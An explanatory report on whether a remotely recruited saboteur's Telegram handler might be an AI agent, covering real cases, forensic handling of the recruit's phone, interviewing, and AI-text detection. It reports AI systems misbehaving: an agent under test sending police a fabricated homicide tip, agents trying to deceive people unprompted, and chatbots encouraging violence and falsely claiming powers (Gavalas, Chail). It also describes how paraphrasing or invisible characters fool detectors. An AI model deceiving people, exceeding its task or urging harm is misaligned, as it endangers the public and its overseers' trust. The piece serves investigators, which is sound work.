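# What an arrested recruit could reveal about an AI handler

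## The arrested recruit and the four possible handlers

In remote recruitment, a handler finds, instructs and pays a recruit over the internet to carry out tasks, and the two never meet. The handler can be a person or a piece of software. Remote recruitment has become a common way to commission sabotage in Europe, such as arson or the filming of military sites. The handlers investigators have traced so far were people, some of them working for a state. But software can now hold a conversation, plan a series of steps and send money, so police who have arrested a recruit and know the handler's username may have to ask whether the handler was an AI system, and whether anything the recruit carries could show it.

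In an invented case, a man of 22 looks for casual work in a job chat on the messaging app Telegram and writes to the username in an advertisement. The reply offers him money to photograph a bus depot. He sends the photographs and receives a payment in cryptocurrency. A week later, a message from the same username offers him more to start a fire there. He receives part of the money in advance and the rest after he sends a video of the flames. Police arrest him two days later. They have his phone, his chat with the username and records of three cryptocurrency payments. The man never heard a voice or saw a face. He assumes he was dealing with a man somewhere in Russia, but he has no particular reason to think so.

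### Remote recruitment and the dead-end arrest

Real recruitment works in much the same way. For more than six months, reporters from Vot Tak, an independent Russian-language outlet in Poland, posed as job seekers and answered advertisements on Telegram. *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026), published by Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, is a shortened English version of what they found.

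More than 20 million of the advertisements appeared in Telegram job chats between the start of 2026 and the summer. On 12 May alone, some 10,000 nearly identical posts offered "simple technical work" and gave the same contact, an account named Jan Pol. Intermediary accounts post the advertisements for the recruiters, and many of these accounts disappear within days. Vot Tak examined several dozen of them and found none with a Ukrainian phone number; more than 80% had numbers from India, Iran and Arab countries. Some had plainly belonged to someone else. One account, which posted in Ukrainian under the name Ostap Solohubov, still had dozens of photographs of what looked like an Iranian family.

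Recruiters drop the pretence in the private chat. Jan Pol told the reporter in the first message that the work was illegal. The price list that followed offered $500 for a cell tower in Ukraine, $1,000 for a vehicle belonging to an army recruitment centre and $7,000 for a police building. By May 2026 the standard list also included work in the European Union. Recruiters offered $1,500 for a NATO vehicle in Lithuania and $3,000 for the Riga office of a Ukrainian community organisation, and The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* reports another $3,000 offer for a Ukrainian-linked site in Poland. Recruiters often assigned a smaller task first, such as filming soldiers near a training ground.

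The recruiters promised to send money to a bank card or cryptocurrency wallet within an hour of receiving a video of the finished job. In one conversation, according to Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026), the recruiter insisted that the reporter film the fire with an app called Timestamp Camera. Undercover reporters for the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project had earlier received the same demand for a video and the same promise of cryptocurrency after the mission, according to its *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024).

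A recruit who comes in by this route knows very little. The account that carried the advertisement may no longer exist, the phone number behind the handler's account may belong to a country the handler has never visited, and the recruit has no other contact. The result is often a dead-end arrest, after which the only lead to the handler is an online username. In February 2026, police in Kalush, Ukraine, arrested a 19-year-old woman on suspicion of burning a serviceman's vehicle, and investigators could say only that an unidentified contact in a Telegram chat had given her the assignment. In May, two men from Cherkasy received 15 years each for burning a railway relay station and two vehicles. The court records describe their handlers as unidentified individuals with multiple accounts. Vot Tak counted 47 convictions for sabotage or terrorist acts in Ukraine in the first five months of 2026,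 33 of which involved recruitment through Telegram.

A handler loses little when police catch such a recruit. According to LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram*, Ukrainian officials call them the "$300 people", after a standard price.

Still, the term describes what police hold on the day of the arrest, and they may find more later. Roonemaa and Grozev (2025) reported that Lithuanian authorities had publicly named three suspects in sabotage operations that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran over Telegram. VSquare, the Central European outlet that published the story, described an international team with investigators from nine countries. The operations used explosive parcels that travelled between the Baltic states and Poland for almost a month, leaving far more to trace than a chat does. US prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu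 of spying on a defence technology company on instructions he received over Telegram, and his case also involves physical evidence. RTTNews' *Russian Arrested For Spying On Silicon Valley Defense Company Over Ukraine Support* (2026) lists two intercepted packages of false identity documents, two laptops, two iPhones and about $18,000 in cash. In the invented case, nobody sent the man anything by post, so police have no such deliveries to trace.

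### Models, agents and the computers they run on

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small chunk. A chatbot is a language model that a person talks to. An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps using tools such as a browser, messaging or payments. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes how an agent with a goal takes a step, observes what happened and uses that to choose the next step. The depot job would have needed two tools, a messaging account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

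An investigator needs to know whose computer the model runs on. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on computers they control. A customer's software can send text to the model and get text back through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to call another. Provider records are the records of a model's use held by the company that runs or hosts it. They consist of the customer's account details and payments and, for as long as the company keeps them, the prompts (what the model received), outputs (what it produced) and tool calls (each request to use a tool).

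Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a suitable computer, so no AI company logs its use. Few people own a computer powerful enough for the larger models, and many rent one from a hosting company, which has billing records for the customer but ordinarily no transcript of the model's conversations. Researchers at the security firm Symantec point out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that running a model always costs someone money, in processing time or in fees. The agent they had caught was built to hijack strangers' models and leave them with that cost, so the person who pays may not be the culprit.

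The word "bot" in case files calls for caution, because a Telegram bot is any account that a program operates, and most such programs follow a fixed script. The Insider's *"Job portal" in Poland is used by pro-Russian forces to recruit saboteurs* describes an earlier Vot Tak investigation that found sabotage "vacancies" in Polish chats, where a paid bot served only to post notices. Russia's security service, the FSB, claims that a dating bot was used to recruit teenagers for arson. Nobody has verified the claim, and even in the FSB's account, as relayed in UA.News' *The FSB reported that Russian teenagers were being recruited* (2026), people made the threats that drove the teenagers to act.

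### The four explanations

Suppose the police in the depot case have read the whole chat and still do not know who or what was behind the username. Four explanations fit the chat, and they differ in who else there is to arrest.

A human handler writes the messages without a model. One example is the recruiter behind the Jan Pol account, who called himself Sasha. He told Vot Tak's reporter that he spent 18 hours a day answering 100 to 150 messages, earned $15,000 a month and got the blame when a recruit made a mistake. These claims rest on his word alone, and he may have been lying about most of them, but he did go away to consult a "senior boss" and come back with a new assignment. If the account is what it seems, police who trace the username to a person will find Sasha, and if they can trace his contacts, his boss and whoever pays them both.

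A machine-assisted handler is a person who directs the recruit and uses a model to draft or translate the messages. The people to arrest are the same as when no model is used, but a company may now hold a copy of part of the correspondence. LBC reports a similar case from Kharkiv, in which a 69-year-old man received AI-generated images that showed a Ukrainian commander as a Russian collaborator. His Russian handler then arranged a pistol for him, which failed to fire. A person apparently chose the target and obtained the gun.

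A delegated agent is an AI agent that runs the recruit because a person told it to. No such case of recruitment is public, but there is one in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. If an agent ran the depot job this way, the person who gave the order is still guilty, but may never have read the chat and may not know that the man in custody exists. Police would have to look for whoever set the agent up, and the chat may contain nothing that person wrote.

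The last possibility is an unsanctioned agent, an AI agent that runs the recruit although nobody told it to. It pays a stranger as a way of completing some other task. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or access to a tool. So an investigation could well lead to a real account holder who did not know about the fire and did not want it.

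It is hard to say whether that account holder has committed a crime. Joshua Krook, a fellow at the University of Antwerp, examines the question in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper about agents that hire people for physical jobs. He pairs five scenarios with the people who might be held responsible in each, which gives twenty combinations. According to Help Net Security's summary, one combination brings direct criminal liability under existing law, in which a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards and prompts a crime. Ten depend on a particular state of mind, such as recklessness, and nine bring no liability. The gap in liability is widest where an agent pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means, or where agents recruit other agents. In the depot case, the recruit knew that he was starting a fire, so he might be the only person a court can convict.

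Each of the last two explanations can fit a different part of the same job. Suppose someone told an agent to get photographs of the depot and put pressure on the bus company, and the agent thought of the fire by itself. That person delegated the photographs but arguably not the fire. The messages on the recruit's phone would read the same whether or not the person had ordered the fire, because the recruit never saw the agent's instructions.

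### Whether it has happened

An unsanctioned agent would have to be able to hire people and be willing to mislead them, and there is evidence of both. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people through an API and pay them through escrow. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил человеку* (2026) reported what it called the first documented payment of this kind, $100 for holding up a sign, though the evidence is the payee's own screenshots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which agents tried to deceive real people without being instructed to, but the attempts failed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, count "recruiting human assistance" among the signs that people are losing control of an AI system. However, recruitment is not among the eleven behaviours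 that their summary says researchers have already documented.

News searches up to 19 November 2026 found no report of police arresting a person whom an unsanctioned agent had tasked. In the nearest cases, the idea came from the person rather than the AI. A chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, but he had the intention before those conversations, and the chatbot could neither pay him nor act. In November 2026 Hungarian police arrested a 22-year-old foreign student in Budapest after she told a chatbot that she planned to kill an acquaintance, according to 444's *Elfogták a Budapesten élő külföldi nőt, aki mesterséges intelligenciával chatelt* (2026). She said that she had been drunk and meant nothing by it, and prosecutors decided to release her.

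How much the lack of reported AI handlers tells us depends on how likely anyone was to notice one. When an arrest leads no further, the handler is recorded as an "unidentified contact", whatever was behind the account. Vot Tak's count of verdicts records the channel of recruitment but doesn't show what kind of handler was involved. Ukraine's security service attributes about 800 crimes in 2025 alone to Russian commissions, and a few cases with an AI handler would not stand out among them. People who receive messages from an AI are also poor at recognising them. On 18 July 2026 an agent that Anthropic was testing sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it, but nobody at the department knew that a machine had written it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had found the tip on 28 September in what PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false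 tip to Philly police* describes as a review of its own test records. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

Suppose, to take a made-up figure, that police would recognise an unsanctioned agent in one such arrest out of twenty. If ten such arrests had taken place, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none had come to light. The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against hundreds of cases but hardly any evidence against three.

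The absence of a reported case counts for somewhat more when the model runs on an AI company's own computers, because the companies have begun to look for such cases and publish what they find. Anthropic's October report covered several kinds of unintended action by its agents, and press accounts such as *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) mention incomplete visa applications and the false tip, but no paid recruit. In the Budapest case, the company told the FBI what the student had written, and Hungarian police had her in custody four days after the FBI warned them. When an open-weight model runs on a rented machine, no AI company has a transcript to review, so a search of this kind would find nothing.

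## Securing the recruit's phone, messages and testimony

If the handler is an open-weight model running on a rented machine, the recruit's phone may hold the only copy of the conversation that police can reach. Part of that copy can disappear while the phone is in an evidence bag. Later steps, such as testing the wording and tracing the money, depend on what officers save in the first hours.

### The first hours

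Officers have to cut the phone off from the network before they do anything else with it. On Telegram, either party to an ordinary private chat can delete any message from both phones, however old it is, and the deletion takes effect as soon as the other phone is online. A handler who has stopped getting answers can empty the chat in seconds. Flight mode, or a bag that blocks radio signals, prevents this. Any laptop or tablet logged in to the recruit's account also has to be taken offline.

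The phone should stay switched on and on a charger. Once its owner has entered the passcode, a modern phone keeps the encryption keys to most of its data in memory until it restarts, and forensic software can extract far more data in that state. An iPhone restarts automatically if nobody unlocks it for three days, and Google added a similar feature to Android in 2025. If police arrest the depot recruit on a Friday evening and nobody examines his phone until Tuesday, they may need his passcode to read most of what is on it.

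Next, a technician makes a forensic copy, often called an image, of the phone's files, including the database where the messaging app stores its chats. The technician then computes the copy's hash. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the copy. A defence expert can recompute the hash a year later to confirm that the copy is the same.

Even a good copy of the phone can have gaps, because Telegram keeps ordinary chats on its own servers and the phone stores only the parts it has loaded. The first week of a long chat may be missing, for example. Once the first copy is safe, police who have the legal authority can reconnect the account under supervision and export the rest. If the handler has deleted everything by then, they still have the first copy. Telegram's "secret chats" are stored only on the two phones that took part, so police can't export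 missing parts of them from the servers.

Photos and messages with a timer disappear first, sometimes within seconds of the recruit opening them. Android's notification history, if the owner has turned it on, lasts about a day and can contain the text of messages that the handler has since deleted. The advertisement and the account that posted it may last only a few days, judging by the intermediary accounts that Vot Tak followed, so somebody should also save the job chat on the day of the arrest. The cryptocurrency payments are the least urgent because the public ledger keeps them. To start tracing them, officers need the wallet app's data from the phone, above all the addresses and the identifier of each payment.

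### The account number and the original files

Telegram gives every account a permanent number when its owner opens it. The owner can change or give up the username, and a stranger can then take it, so an officer who writes down only the username may find a different person behind it a month later. Display names, such as Jan Pol, need not be unique. With the number, police in two cities can discover that two recruits had the same handler, even if the handler's username is different on each phone. The number is also the safest way to identify the account when police ask Telegram for records. The ordinary app does not display it, but it is in the app's database and in the machine-readable export from Telegram's desktop program.

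Many case files contain screenshots instead, because anyone can take one. A screenshot preserves much less:

| | Screenshot | Forensic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's account | Display name, sometimes the username | The permanent account number as well |
| Time of a message | Usually hour and minute, in the phone's time zone | Date and time to the second |
| Edited message | The word "edited" | Also the time of the last edit |
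| Text | A picture of the words | The characters themselves, including links hidden behind words |
| Voice notes and files | An icon | The files |
| Protection against tampering | None | A hash |

A screenshot loses the seconds from message times, which matter for studying how fast the handler answered, and some characters, which matter for testing whether a model wrote the text. It is also easy to fake. It is still better than nothing, and if the phone is about to lock, an officer should film the screen while scrolling through the chat.

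Police need voice notes and pictures in their original form. Telegram compresses a picture sent as a photo and removes most of its metadata, but a picture sent as a file arrives unaltered and may still carry the name of the camera or program that made it. If that program is an image generator, police learn that the picture was made with AI, but the handler may still be a person, as he apparently was in the Kharkiv case.

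The phone may also hold evidence of AI use that has nothing to do with the handler. A recruit who reads Russian badly may have used a chatbot to translate every message and write his replies. The technician will then find a chatbot app, an account and pages of model output, all from the recruit's own use. Police should identify this use early, because the recruit's half of the conversation may be machine text even if the handler was a person.

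### Bots and ordinary accounts

A developer can openly register a Telegram account as a bot. Telegram then labels it as one, its username normally ends in "bot", and it cannot write to anyone who has not contacted it first. Police can see all this on the recruit's phone.

A person can also open an ordinary account with a phone number and then let a program log in and send the messages. Telegram publishes the interface that such programs use, and it lets business users connect a bot that answers private chats in their name. In either case, the recruit sees an ordinary name and picture. If the depot handler was an AI agent with its own messaging account, the account would probably have looked like an ordinary person's.

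So the missing bot label is hardly evidence of a human handler. Its presence is also weak evidence of an AI handler, because scripted bots carry it, as do bots that only pass messages to people, such as in customer service. Police can note which kind of account the handler used and ask Telegram how that account logged in.

### Interviewing the recruit

The recruit can describe things that are not in the chat, such as a phone call or a message that disappeared. It is best to let him tell the whole story before anyone shows him the transcript, and the interviewer should not be the first to mention AI. Once a detective has asked whether the handler might have been a machine, the recruit is likely to remember moments as odd that had not seemed odd before. He may also expect a lighter sentence if a computer talked him into it.

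The interviewer can start by asking which chat the advertisement was in, who wrote first, and whether the conversation moved to another app. The interviewer should then ask about anything that happened outside the chat, such as someone leaving a package or turning up at the depot to watch. Anyone else who was physically involved is a new lead, whether a person or an AI sent them.

If the handler never called, police learn little, because a person hiding an accent or a face also has reason to avoid calls. If the handler did call, police should ask the recruit whether the voice reacted to a passing siren or an interruption, and how long it paused before answering. A voice alone doesn't prove that the handler is human, because software can talk. A live video call would be better evidence, but video can also be faked.

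The most useful evidence is probably how the handler responded to surprises, such as a locked depot gate or a recruit who sent the wrong photograph, asked for double the money or went silent for two days. People remember such moments well, and the chat shows what the handler wrote next. Sasha, the recruiter behind the Jan Pol account, had to ask his boss. A handler who solves every problem immediately, at any hour, without asking anyone, fits an AI agent somewhat better, but an experienced criminal who is free to make his own decisions might do the same.

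The handler's mistakes about the place are worth listing separately. A handler might describe a side entrance that builders closed off three years ago, or a bus line that no longer runs. A person working abroad from an old map would make the same mistakes, so they don't show whether the handler is a person or a model. If a mistake matches an out-of-date web page, it does show where the handler got the information. A detail that was never true, such as a door code for a door with an ordinary lock, points a little more towards a model, since models often produce plausible but false details, though human liars invent details too.

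Finally, the interviewer should ask about refusals. AI companies train their models to decline requests that would help a crime, and a model playing a part may briefly break character. If the handler ever declined to go on, told the recruit to seek help or wrote that it was an AI, that is stronger evidence of an AI than a general impression of the conversation. Police can infer little from a chat with no refusals, because a human handler wouldn't refuse to go along with their own plan and users can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model.

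### Whether "he seemed human" means anything

Most recruits would probably say that the handler seemed human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) tested how reliable such impressions are. Each participant chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, some of them students and the rest paid volunteers from an online panel, completed 1,023 rounds. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its rounds when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and in 36% without those instructions.

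A recruit is in a worse position to spot an AI than the participants were. They knew that one partner was a program and were trying to identify it. They did best when they typed something strange or tried to trick the program into ignoring its instructions, which a recruit waiting to be paid has little reason to do. But they had only five minutes, and a recruit may have had weeks.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel and colleagues (2025) compared a model with human operators in week-long text conversations, without telling participants which they had. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human operators. The researchers did not ask participants to identify the machine, but a week of messages evidently did not stop them from trusting it.

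Detectives who read the chat afterwards may be no better than the recruit at telling whether the handler was an AI. In a 2024 experiment by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, people read transcripts of others questioning a person or a model. The readers were less accurate than the original questioners and worse than chance. They also judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans.

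A recruit's statement that his handler seemed human may be only weak evidence that the handler was human. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the interview police think there is a 10% chance that the depot handler was an AI agent, and that a recruit would call a human handler human 95% of the time and an AI agent human 80% of the time. If he says "he seemed human", the chance of an AI agent falls to about 8.6%. If he says the handler seemed like a machine, it rises to about 31%. But that rise depends on recruits mistaking only one human handler in twenty for a machine, and a busy recruiter who works from a price list can easily sound like one. If recruits made that mistake with one human handler in five, the statement would leave the chance at 10%.

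The chat may still settle whether the handler was an AI, but only through something specific, such as a refusal, a pattern in the wording or a pattern in the timing.

### Two cases in which the chatbot was known

In two earlier cases, the user had opened the chatbot himself, so nobody had to work out what had written the messages. Enough of the chatbots' words survived to show what a model's side of such a conversation can look like.

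Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had been writing to "Sarai", a chatbot he had created in the app Replika. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, quotes some of the exchange. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." He wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the queen, and Sarai called this "very wise". When he doubted that he could get in, it answered, "yes, you can do it."

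Krook reports that the judge counted this encouragement among the reasons for the crime. He argues that a person who had written the same words would probably be guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement. He cites a 1997 appeal ruling, under which a man who learns that someone means to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has given enough encouragement. Because so few words can count, police need to know exactly which message each reply answered, and a forensic copy preserves that order. In the lines Krook quotes, the plan is always Chail's, and the chatbot agrees with it.

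The case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, more closely resembles that of a recruit taking orders from a handler. In August 2025 he began using Google's chatbot Gemini for things like shopping and travel, and on 12 August he started speaking with it aloud. That night he told it it was "way too real", according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, an account of the complaint his father later filed. By September, according to the complaint, the chatbot was calling him its husband and had told him that federal agents were watching him, and it then sent him on armed "missions".

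On 29 September he drove to a storage site near Miami's airport with knives, to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot to serve as the chatbot's body. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) quotes instructions to ensure the "complete destruction" of the vehicle and the witnesses. No truck came. Two days later Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code did not work, Gemini replied that the mission had been compromised and told him to withdraw, according to To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. He died by suicide on 2 October. About two weeks later his father found the chat logs on his computer, which ran to about 2,000 pages when printed.

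Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, for wrongful death and a defective product. Google says that the conversations were a long fantasy role play, that Gemini made clear it was an AI and that it referred the user to a crisis hotline many times. It also says its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are not perfect. As of April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 2 June. The complaint's account was therefore still an allegation.

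Both sides in the Gavalas case can find support in the same chat record. The complaint quotes Gavalas asking whether this was role play and Gemini answering "No". The Journal's reporters, who reviewed transcripts, found several places where Gemini reminded him that it was a language model playing a part, after which the story resumed. NDTV counts at least 12 attempts by Gemini to intervene and reports that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into the fiction. The complaint does not include full transcripts, so an outsider cannot tell how often each happened. Police who rely on the twenty messages a recruit chose to photograph cannot tell either.

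The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. In *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, O'Brien (2026) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether any human reviewer saw the worst conversations. Such flags never reach the user's device, so police can get them only from the company.

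### What a handler claims about itself

Gavalas photographed the number plate of a black SUV and sent the picture to Gemini. Gemini's reply, which Chow quotes from the complaint, began "Plate received. Running it now" and said that the plate belonged to a vehicle "from the Miami operation" and that the agents had followed him home. According to IBTimes UK, Gemini had not run the plate. Gemini also claimed to have broken into a file server at a Department of Homeland Security office, and it offered to find him a "vetted" arms broker.

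A recruit may report similar claims from his handler: that it belongs to Russian intelligence, that it has people in his town, or that it can see his police file. Those claims are not evidence of the handler's powers, even if the handler is human, because human handlers also gain from seeming powerful. An AI agent connected to the right tools might be able to look something up, but its messages could read exactly like Gemini's invention, so police have to check the claims outside the chat. For example, they can check whether a plate number belonged to the person the handler named and, if the register logs searches, whether anyone searched for that plate on the day of the claim.

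A handler's answer is significant only if it is correct and the handler could not have found it in public or learned it from the recruit. The address of a storage site doesn't meet this standard, because anyone can find it. Edelson says that his client's son believed the missions partly because the places existed, and the Miami Herald notes that the companies were real too. A correct home address for the driver of the SUV would have been more significant.

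The missions in the Gavalas case make little sense as an AI's plan to get itself a body. The complaint gives that reading some support, since it alleges that the chatbot took on a persona Gavalas had not asked for and proposed the missions itself. But there was no truck, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the mannequin existed either. A system trying to get a body would have had a reason to send him somewhere that had one. The chatbot paid nobody, and its reported actions had no effect except through Gavalas. A language model that continues a spy story will produce a next mission, and a reason why the last one failed, whether or not it is pursuing anything.

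The words were still dangerous. Gavalas went to the site with knives, and if the truck had come, people could have died on the instructions of a system that had no goal their deaths would serve. His case means that the confident orders in the depot chat could have come from an agent with a goal, from one that was only continuing a story, or from a person. To tell an agent with a goal from one continuing a story, police would need signs of action outside the chat. The depot case has some, since three payments arrived.

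## Testing whether a language model wrote the messages

The three payments show that someone or something acted outside the depot chat, but they don't show what wrote the messages. To find that out, an analyst can test the wording in several ways, and the best tests make very few mistakes on ordinary prose. A handler's messages are harder to judge because most are only a line or two long and many are in a language the handler may not speak well.

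The analyst should work from the characters in the forensic copy, in the language the recruit received, because a police translation may itself be machine-generated. Even the original text may need invisible characters removed. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) added such characters to human texts, and one of their nine detectors then flagged 98% of those texts as AI. When they removed the characters, the rate fell back to 1%.

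### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, a developer collects many texts by people and many by language models, labels each one and feeds them to a neural network. Training adjusts the network until its output, usually a number between 0 and 1, is high for machine text and low for human text. The developer then runs it on human texts left out of the training and picks a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, score above. That share is the false positive rate.

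A score of "98% AI" means that the text resembles the machine examples far more than the human ones. It does not mean that there is a 2% chance a human wrote it.

Pangram, a commercial classifier, has the best published results for detecting machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested it and three other detectors on a large collection of human and machine texts. Pangram almost never mistook one for the other, and its accuracy largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words, where the other detectors gave mixed results. The company claims that it wrongly flags only one human text in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram*.

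A classifier can do much worse on text unlike its training examples. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that one classifier wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human passages. It had partly learned to treat shortness as a sign of machine writing, and training it on human and machine texts of similar length cut the rate to 13.2%. With a separate threshold for 50-word texts, the rate fell to 1.3%, and the classifier still caught 67.3% of machine passages, though only 45.9% and 61.3% of those from two models built for Kazakh. Police who test Ukrainian or Lithuanian messages with a tool tuned on English might get error rates similar to the original 26.9% and have no way of knowing.

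Translation causes a similar problem. Shill and Nandi ran a classifier called RADAR on human texts that a program had translated into another language and back. It flagged 37% of them, although its threshold was meant to flag 1% of human texts. A human handler who types in Russian and sends the output of a translation program leaves comparable text on the recruit's phone. Detectors may also wrongly flag messages from handlers who write in a foreign language without help. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native writers of English.

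### How predictable the words are

Statistical tests need no labelled examples. They rely on the fact that a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "leave the money in the", a model might give "car" a probability of 10% and "aquarium" 0.01%. The analyst feeds the handler's message to a model and records the probability of each token that actually came next. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

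score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, and n is the number of tokens. Machine text tends to score higher, because models mostly generate words to which other models also assign high probability.

This average doesn't distinguish plain writing from machine writing, since a price list is predictable whoever typed it. A test called Binoculars corrects for this by using two models. It divides how unpredictable the text is under the first model by how unpredictable the second model's predictions are under the first. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual words with words a model might have generated in the same places.

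Shill and Nandi found that, at thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts, Binoculars caught 74% of machine texts and the simple average caught 21%. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the texts once, they caught 68% and 6%. For eight of the nine detectors, which model wrote the text changed the results more than any editing did.

### Short messages and whole chats

The scores of short human texts vary more than those of long ones because each score is an average over fewer tokens, so more short texts cross a threshold set for long texts. Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated in *How Short Is Too Short?* that a threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens flags about 12% at 50 tokens, if the average human score does not change with length. When they tested encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, a Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% at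 ten tokens, about the length of "Send the video when it's done, then you get paid".

An analyst can avoid these false flags by setting a separate threshold for each text length, but the test then misses most short machine-written texts. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a flag if a model wrote the text divided by the probability of a flag if a person did.

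| Test | Length | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 10 tokens | 10.5% | 5% | 2 |
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 50 tokens | 21.6% | 5% | 4 |
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 200 tokens | 59.1% | 5% | 12 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Shill and Nandi) | 50 words | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| RADAR (Shill and Nandi) | 50 words | 74% | 61% | 1.2 |
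| Kazakh classifier (*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*) | 50 words | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52 |

RADAR catches three quarters of short machine texts, but it also flags most short human ones, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that a machine wrote the text. The studies disagree about Binoculars, whose performance held steady at every length in Shill and Nandi's test. That test used a different collection of texts and older models, which may explain the difference.

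The kind of text matters as well as its length. At 50 tokens and with the same threshold, Janga and Zhan's simple predictability test flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages. The right comparison for the depot chat would be chats of about the same length, in the same language, by handlers known to be human. Chats from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are the safest choice.

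Suppose police have 199 such chats, and three of them score at least as high as the depot chat. Janga and Zhan's method adds one to both numbers and divides, which gives 4/200, or 2%. If the depot handler was a person much like the others, a score this high would occur at most about 2% of the time.

Police usually have a whole chat, and pooling the messages recovers some of the lost accuracy. Janga and Zhan give a formula for how much text the simple predictability test needs to catch 80% of machine texts while flagging 5% of human ones:

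length needed = length tested × ((1.645 × human spread + 0.84 × machine spread) / gap)²

At 200 tokens, the gap between the average machine and human scores was 0.46 and the spreads (standard deviations) were 0.42 and 0.46, so the test needs about 5.5 times as much text, or 1,100 tokens. If the depot handler sent 80 messages of 12 words, they would total 960 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens in English. That is more than the test needs, although Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

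The estimate also assumes one continuous text. The first words of any text are hard to predict, and at ten tokens the gap had shrunk to 0.13. By the same formula, an analyst who scored each ten-token message separately and averaged the results would need about 600 messages, or 6,000 tokens, compared with about 1,100 tokens of continuous text of the same kind. The analyst would probably do better to let the model read the whole conversation, including the recruit's messages, and score only the handler's words. Janga and Zhan did not try this.

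Before pooling the messages, the analyst should remove repeats. If the handler pasted the same price list five times, a model with the first copy in its context can predict the later copies almost perfectly, even if a person wrote the original.

Long chats can also change how people write. *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025) reports that in conversations of at least 100 turns between people and chatbots, Binoculars scored the people's messages as increasingly machine-like over time. A recruiter who reads model drafts all day might pick up the same habits.

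### What a flag is worth

Suppose police have seized 1,000 handler accounts, and models wrote the messages in 20 of them. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the machine-written accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It would flag 18 of the 20 and about 20 of the other 980, so only about 48% of the flagged accounts would be machine-written.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The test is 45 times as likely to flag a machine-written account as a human-written one (90% divided by 2%). Before the test, the odds that an account was machine-written were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 45 makes them 45 to 49, a probability of 48%.

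With the Binoculars figures for 50 tokens, the detector would flag four machine-written accounts and 49 human ones, so a flag would be right about 8% of the time. With Pangram's claimed rate of one false flag in 24,000, there would probably be no false flags. That rate may not hold for a handler's messages, though Jabarian and Imas give some reason to hope it does, at least for short text. Police could check by running the tool on chats from recruiters they have already identified as people, but they would need thousands of chats to confirm a rate that low.

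A second detector is a weak check on the first if both react to stiff, textbook phrasing, because both will then flag messages from a human recruiter who learned the language from a textbook as machine-written.

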